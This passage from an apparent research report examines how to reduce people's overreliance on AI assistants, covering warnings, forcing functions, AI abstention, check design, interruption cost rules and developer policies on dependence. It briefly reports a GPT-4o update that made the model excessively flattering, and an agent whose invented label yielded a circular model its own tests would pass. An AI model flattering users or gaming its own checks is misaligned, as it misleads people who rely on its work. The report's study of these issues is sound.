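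Suppose users at first disagree with an AI on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, the number of bad decisions would be

plain advice: 80 × 34% + 20 × 56% ≈ 38

highlighted words: 80 × 48% + 20 × 38% = 46

reminder to verify: 80 × 29% + 20 × 44% = 32

Highlighting would prevent about four accepted errors and cause about eleven rejections of good advice.

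The reminder may not work as well on other tasks. When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, none of the changes significantly improved that ratio. Bo and colleagues also doubt that the same reminder would keep working after long use, because people learn to ignore repeated warnings. The reminder may be most useful for new or occasional users.

### Making people think before they accept

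A cognitive forcing function makes users do some thinking before they can accept an output. Buçinca and colleagues tested such functions before chatbots became common. The functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people often disliked the versions that worked best, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

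The simplest version asks users to answer before they see the AI's output, which gives them something to compare it with. Everyone answered first in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, so those experiments can't measure how well this works. The same is true of the experiment with the logic questions, where people who saw plain advice still switched to the AI's wrong answer 56% of the time when they had first disagreed with it. In the dermatology study, lay people seemed less deferential when they answered first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

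Answering first probably helps most when the user's own answer is reasonably likely to be right. Participants working alone got only 36% of the five-option logic questions right, so many had little reason to defend their first answer. A payroll beginner who has to guess the sick pay first may also abandon the guess as soon as the assistant gives a figure. Guessing could still show the beginner what they don't know, which might prompt them to ask a colleague.

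Leaving out the AI's final answer is another kind of forcing. It slowed people down in both tasks, and in the bean task they took nearly twice as long relative to their first attempt. For students the delay may be worthwhile, because the guided maths tutor that withheld answers largely avoided the harm to learning.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan from an AI and a draft the AI had written from that plan. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group took short quizzes on the assumptions behind the plan's steps. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

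People who took the quiz missed significantly fewer errors than those who did the "what if" exercise, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the quiz reduced overreliance most effectively. The quiz group was the most accurate at judging plans before adjustment for differences between participants. After adjustment, however, the odds of judging a plan correctly were 55% lower with the quiz than with no exercise, so the case for the quiz is weak.

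Rates of underreliance didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than the quiz alone, even though the combination didn't significantly reduce missed errors.

The quiz may still help. In a separate set of interviews, one person realised while answering it that the AI's plan assumed information missing from the task materials. The designer who submitted the flawed attrition model needed to notice the same kind of problem. However, GPT-4o wrote the lists of assumptions and could easily leave out the one that mattered.

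Forcing functions can also increase overreliance. *Who Does What? (2026)* cites research in which they increased automation bias, and mentions physicians who became tired of alerts. If the payroll assistant interrupted every calculation, users would probably learn to click through without reading.

### Should the AI criticise its own answer?

An AI might help novices who don't know which question to ask by stating its assumptions. After calculating someone's sick pay, the payroll assistant could add that it had assumed the person worked full time, which even a beginner could check.

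Microsoft lists AI critiques among its example remedies and cites 2022 research on them, but gives no figures for how much they help. The positive results for second opinions in the April 2026 review are encouraging, but they may not apply to an AI critiquing its own work, because another adviser may catch mistakes that the AI misses.

An AI critique can also be wrong. One of the novices in the attrition study had agents criticise each other's work and still submitted a circular model. A second AI can also reinforce a user's own mistake, as seemed to happen in the quiz tournament.

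Critiques that object to correct outputs may cause underreliance, especially among novices. A payroll manager can dismiss a mistaken warning about part-time rules, but a beginner may change a figure that was right. Teams should therefore test critiques on correct outputs as well as on planted errors.

### When the AI declines to answer

An AI that declines doubtful questions can prevent errors without asking users to spot them. This should help novices most. Suppose the payroll assistant gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a novice accepts 16 of those errors while an expert accepts 4. Now suppose it declines 15 questions, 10 of which it would have got wrong. If each user still accepts the same share of wrong answers, the novice accepts 8 fewer errors than before and the expert 2 fewer, while both lose 5 correct answers.

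When an AI sometimes declines to give advice, this can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. The AI gave a randomly chosen half of them advice on every decision. For the other half, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told these participants that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its input would help.

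The AI advised everyone on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their financial skills highly, 53.3% accepted this advice if the AI had sometimes declined to answer earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always answered. Among people who rated their skills lower, 68.1% accepted it if the AI had sometimes declined and 73.4% if it had always answered. The effect of declining differed significantly between the two groups, but the drop among people with lower self-ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

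Declining to answer seems to have kept the self-rated experts from disregarding the AI's advice. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted advice about equally often in both conditions before the AI first declined. Afterwards, those whose AI had declined accepted it 67% of the time, compared with 41% among those whose AI always answered.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase in acceptance to reduced mental effort. The self-rated experts did find the advice less tiring to deal with when the AI sometimes declined, while the others reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort explains only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point increase.

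The groups also don't divide people by how much they know. When the researchers used participants' decision accuracy instead of their self-ratings, the difference in the effect disappeared. Some of the self-rated experts were probably overconfident beginners. Such people may reject help they need, so an AI that sometimes stays silent could help them.

The AI's advice was always sound, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. The experiment therefore measured people's willingness to take good advice and can't show whether withholding advice helps them reject bad advice. A real assistant would also need to decline the right questions. If it doesn't give beginners an answer, it should at least refer them to someone who can help.

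### Making the check itself easier

An explanation or a source helps only users who can judge it. A beginner who opens the sick-pay policy still has to find the exception and understand that it applies. Microsoft asks teams to consider novices who don't know enough to spot mistakes. Users also have to feel that checking is worth the effort, and Bo and colleagues cite research suggesting that people won't engage with an explanation more complicated than the task.

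A better check relies on knowledge the user already has. The payroll assistant could recalculate a past case for which the firm knows the right amount and show the two figures side by side. The beginner only has to notice whether they match. Similarly, a runnable test compares a program's output with a result that somebody worked out beforehand.

A product can place each claim in a written answer next to the passage that supports it. *PaperTrail (2026)* presents an interface that does this for questions about research papers. The reader doesn't have to search a whole document, though a novice may still not understand the passage. The writing tool that showed how closely a draft resembled the AI's text did not make it easier to check claims against their sources.

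The experiments on sources and uncertainty give only indirect evidence that making AI output easier to check reduces overreliance. People who opened a source did better when the AI was wrong, and Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with evidence shown in the interface than with evidence behind a link. Neither result shows how well a novice would do with a worked comparison or a runnable test. A team can find out by running a known-error test on both the old and new designs.

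Tests can also give false reassurance. If the past payroll case involved a full-time employee, the figures would match even though the assistant gets part-time pay wrong. An AI that writes its own tests may repeat its misunderstanding in them. The attrition model, for example, would have passed any test that used the label the agent had invented.

To test against employees who had really left, the designer would have needed a record of who they were, and that need alone would have revealed the problem. Choosing such a test takes someone who knows the work. For the payroll assistant, a specialist could pick a dozen past cases that cover the main exceptions, and beginners could then run them whenever the assistant or the firm's policies changed.

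## How can a team respond without discouraging legitimate use?

A warning that leads novices to stop using a helpful AI can harm them more than the errors it prevents. Teams can reduce that risk by starting with changes that require nothing from users, such as correcting a misleading output, and by interrupting individual users only when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### When a warning does more harm than the errors

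Novices often lose the most if they stop using AI, as the large gains of the least skilled support agents suggest. The novice in the earlier worked example got 12 of 20 cases right alone and 16 with the AI, despite giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in one case.

Suppose a warning prevents 40% of such switches but makes some novices abandon the AI. Those who stay gain an average of 0.4 right answers per 20 cases, while those who leave lose four. If q is the share who leave, the warning does more harm than good when

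4 × q > 0.4 × (1 − q), so q > 9%

A warning that discouraged one novice in ten from using the assistant would leave the group slightly worse off. The result would be different if one AI error could do more damage than several ordinary mistakes, or if the novices who stopped using the assistant asked an expert instead of working alone.

Companies that earn money from use also have a reason to intervene too little, because interruptions that annoy people soon lower usage. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) expected developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users to lose out to competitors. A product that protects novices too little is less likely to lose users this way, because novices can't see the errors they accept and many of those errors never come to light.

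Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, that the company needs Claude to be helpful in order to operate, but they warn that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests and harms their long-term ones. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 GPT-4o update that drew on user feedback and made the model excessively flattering, although OpenAI's own rules discouraged this.

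### From fixing the output to interrupting the user

If many users of the payroll assistant accept the same wrong amount for part-time staff, the team should fix the calculation. This takes none of the users' time and protects people who would have ignored a warning. Until the fix is ready, the assistant could decline to give a total for part-time staff and refer users to an accountant.

Some steps remain risky even in a good product, and the team can add a short check for everyone at those steps. For example, before the first payment goes out, the product can ask how many hours the employee works. A beginner and an accountant can both answer that in seconds. Such checks should be rare, since Askell and Carlsmith include unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks in a list of habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful".

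Optional help suits people who want to understand the work, and others can ignore it. The assistant could have a button that explains the sick-pay rule or reruns a past case. But novices who don't suspect a mistake have little reason to press it, just as most people in the experiment on sources never opened a link.

Interrupting an individual user over a warning sign makes sense only when the stakes are high, such as just before a payment that would be hard to reverse. The message should state the possible problem and a way to resolve it, such as checking the amount against the employee's contract, because a beginner told only to "verify this amount" may not know how.

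### Why act on the moment instead of the person?

The payroll assistant can detect when a calculation involves part-time rules without any information about the user. A system that treats novices differently has to infer who is a novice, and it is often wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, only about 20% of flags correctly identified a novice who had accepted an error.

A wrong guess about a person also does damage for longer than a wrong guess about a single action. A mistaken prompt on one payment might waste a minute, but if the system mislabels an accountant as a novice, perhaps because they write in a second language, they could get simplified answers for months. Even a correct label becomes wrong when the user learns the job or switches to a task they already know.

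Labels would also leave experts without checks that they sometimes need, as the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did.

Users can still tell the assistant how experienced they are. If someone says they have never run a payroll, the assistant can explain more in that conversation without storing a permanent judgement about them.

### When is an interruption worth the time?

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of an interruption with its cost. Interrupt when

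p × e × c > k

where p is the chance that the user will accept an error, e is the share of those errors that the prompt prevents, c is the cost of an error and k is the cost of interrupting.

Suppose 29% of flags are right, as in the earlier example, the prompt prevents 40% of the errors and each interruption takes one minute. The expected saving per interruption is then

error that costs 30 minutes: 0.29 × 0.40 × 30 ≈ 3.5 minutes

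error that costs 5 minutes: 0.29 × 0.40 × 5 ≈ 0.6 minutes

The 30-minute error justifies the interruption and the 5-minute error doesn't. The two sides balance when an error costs about 8.6 minutes.

How strict the detector should be also depends on how much harm an error does. The table shows the net effect of the two settings from the earlier example over 10,000 sessions, after subtracting a minute for every flag.

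| Detector setting | If each error costs 5 minutes | If each error costs 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 1,940 flags, 29% right | Loses 14 hours | Saves 80 hours |
| Stricter: 504 flags, 63% right | Saves 2 hours | Saves 56 hours |

The stricter setting wastes less of people's time, so it is better for errors with minor consequences. The original setting is better for serious ones because it catches more of them, even though most of its flags are wrong.

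These calculations probably overstate the prompt's benefit. In the logic-question experiment, a reminder to verify prevented only about a fifth of the switches to wrong advice. If e is 20%, an error would have to waste about 17 minutes to justify a one-minute interruption.

Interruptions can also lead people to reject good answers. If 5% of wrongly interrupted users threw away a right answer and spent 20 minutes redoing it, the average time lost per interruption would rise by 0.71 × 0.05 × 20 ≈ 0.7 minutes.

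By the same rule, checks for everyone should be short. If users accept an error in 8% of sessions and a check prevents 40% of those errors, a one-minute check in every session is worthwhile only if an error wastes more than 31 minutes. For a ten-second check, the threshold is about 5 minutes. Limiting the check to risky steps would lower the threshold further, because errors are more common there.

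The 29% figure describes complete sessions. A live detector would probably be less accurate, because it has to act before the user accepts the error, when it has less evidence.

An estimate of the harm from an error should include harm to people other than the user. If the payroll assistant underpays an employee, the user may lose half an hour correcting it, but the employee may have gone months without the money. The harm from a wrong drug dose can't sensibly be measured in lost time, and it can justify a check even when a mistake is unlikely.

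### Testing the change on novices and experts

A team could test a new prompt by randomly assigning firms to the old or new version of the payroll assistant. Assigning whole firms keeps colleagues who run the same payroll on the same version. Before the trial, volunteers would take a short payroll test, so that the prompt couldn't affect who counted as a novice.

The team needs to measure how often users accept errors, how often they reject correct answers, how many tasks they complete and how many of them come back. It can measure the first two by giving volunteers a test that contains known errors. It should measure the other two in the live product, because volunteers may keep going out of politeness or because the team is paying them.

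The live part also needs many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted errors from 50% to 40%, the team would need about 390 wrong outputs in each version, divided among several volunteers, if every response were independent. Detecting a fall in the return rate from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 users in each version. Both numbers would be higher in practice, because each person's answers resemble one another and colleagues behave alike. Each expertise group would also need a sample this large.

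Here are some invented results:

| | Novices, old version | Novices, new version | Experts, old version | Experts, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60% | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Right outputs rejected | 8% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Tasks completed | 85% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| Users who returned within a month | 70% | 69% | 80% | 74% |

Suppose the assistant is right on 90 of every 100 outputs. Per 100 outputs, novices using the new version would accept 1.5 fewer errors but reject 1.8 more right answers. The change would be worthwhile for them if accepting an error did more than 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. Experts would accept 0.3 fewer errors and reject 7.2 more right answers, so accepting an error would have to do more than 24 times as much harm. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference.

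The team could let anyone turn the prompt off, which avoids labeling users. Overconfident novices might turn it off too, so the team should check who does before relying on this option.

Completion and return rates can fall even when users are well served. A beginner who abandons a calculation to phone an accountant may have made the best choice, and someone who stops returning may have learned the task. Asking people who leave a short follow-up question would help the team distinguish these users from those who gave up.

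The analysis should also include everyone who started the trial. If the prompt drives away the weakest novices, those who remain will accept fewer errors on average even if the prompt helped nobody. The trial should run long enough for the novelty to wear off, probably several weeks for a product that people use mainly on payday.

### What developers' rules say about dependence

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but they accept reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence would be bad for them.

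The test of whether users would endorse their reliance is easier to apply to delegation than to accepted errors. Almost nobody would endorse paying an employee the wrong amount, but Claude and the user may both be unaware that the amount is wrong. Under a more practical passage, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user mentioned. Similarly, the payroll assistant could mention a missing contract detail while calculating sick pay.

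On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the Model Spec organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on requests that may not match what the person would want after more thought. The model can point out overlooked consequences, such as possible regret over sending an angry email. It should then leave the decision to the user, because a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

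The October 2025 version told the model to help users build tools for handling the wider world, not to make decisions for them. That rule appeared in a section about personal relationships, and its example was a user unsure about a breakup. It offers limited guidance on spreadsheets or payroll, where people often want the AI to produce the answer.

Anthropic's test gives Claude more freedom to infer that dependence is bad for someone, while OpenAI's passage puts more weight on letting the user decide. The two could still lead to much the same behaviour, since Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect users' choices about their own lives. Both companies say that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so the rules are better evidence of the companies' intentions than of how the models treat users.

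Dependence also varies in degree. Anthropic distinguishes between someone who asks whether to send a message now and someone who delegates all their decisions. A rule that treated both as a problem would interrupt much harmless use.

### Learning modes and usage feedback

Learning modes give hints and questions before, or instead of, a finished answer. Users can turn the mode on when they want practice and leave it off when they only need the answer. Since the earlier experiments with hint-giving chatbots had mixed results, a team that offers one should test users later without AI. It should also record who turns the mode on, because keen students may learn more regardless of the design.

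A team can show people how they have been using AI. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced a test version of a dashboard for this on 9 July. The dashboard summarises the topics and tasks a person has brought to Claude over periods of up to a year. It also includes questions, such as which task they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. Users can set quiet hours or break reminders, and can dismiss both.

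The dashboard also gives users feedback on four skills: deciding what to delegate, describing what they want, judging the output and taking responsibility for its use. Feedback on judging output is the most relevant to overreliance. But if a novice never questioned a circular model, the record would contain no error for them to learn from.

Anthropic's announcement does not evaluate whether the dashboard changes how people work. Anthropic also cautions that the summaries can be inaccurate. The dashboard is unavailable on Team and Enterprise plans, which leaves out many workplaces where novices' errors could affect other people.

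The purpose of Claude's Reflect dashboard is also mixed. Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026) notes that the dashboard can suggest new ways for a person to use Claude. Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* describes recommendations for using Claude more efficiently, such as storing background information so the user doesn't have to repeat it. These suggestions may be useful but could increase reliance on Claude without making people better at checking its answers.

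Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* suggests a 15-minute exercise in which colleagues have Claude produce a document on a subject they know well, then look for errors, gaps and unchecked assumptions. This could show people that polished work can be wrong, but it doesn't teach them how to find errors in a subject they don't know. A payroll specialist could adapt the exercise by choosing a flawed calculation and showing beginners how to find the error.

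The guide also suggests telling the AI to challenge mistaken assumptions or say what it is uncertain about. This takes little effort and might have helped the novice engineer who asked ChatGPT for an unnecessary step, but it can't help with errors that the AI doesn't detect.

### Is it paternalistic to intervene?

Critics can object that adults are entitled to hand over work they don't want to do, and that a product team shouldn't decide which skills they should keep. Askell and Carlsmith share some of this concern. Their list of faults includes excessive warnings, unrequested lectures and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions.

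The usual reply is that the user's goal should determine how the assistant helps. Someone who wants to finish the payroll should get a finished payroll, and someone who wants to learn how it works should get explanations and practice. London and Heidari (2023) describe building AI that enhances people's well-being, empowerment and freedom as a more demanding aim than some other ambitions for AI. A team that adopts this aim still has to decide whose idea of well-being to follow, and it can reasonably start by asking users.

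The objection is much stronger against interfering with delegation than against preventing users from accepting the AI's errors. Someone who wants to finish the payroll also wants the amounts to be right, so a brief check of an employee's hours serves their goal. Forcing them to attempt the calculation first doesn't help with that goal, unless they have asked to learn.

A team can't always decide by the user's goals alone. An error may harm someone else, such as an employee whose pay is wrong. That person never agreed to take the risk, so a check that protects them isn't paternalism towards the user. Employers and schools may also reasonably require trainees and pupils to practise, but they should state this requirement openly so that people know why the AI is withholding an answer.

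The help a person wants can also change from one task to the next. A payroll trainee may want only the finished figures an hour before the bank's deadline and a full explanation the following week. An assistant that asks about the current task and lets the trainee switch at any time is more likely to meet both needs than one that stores a single preference.
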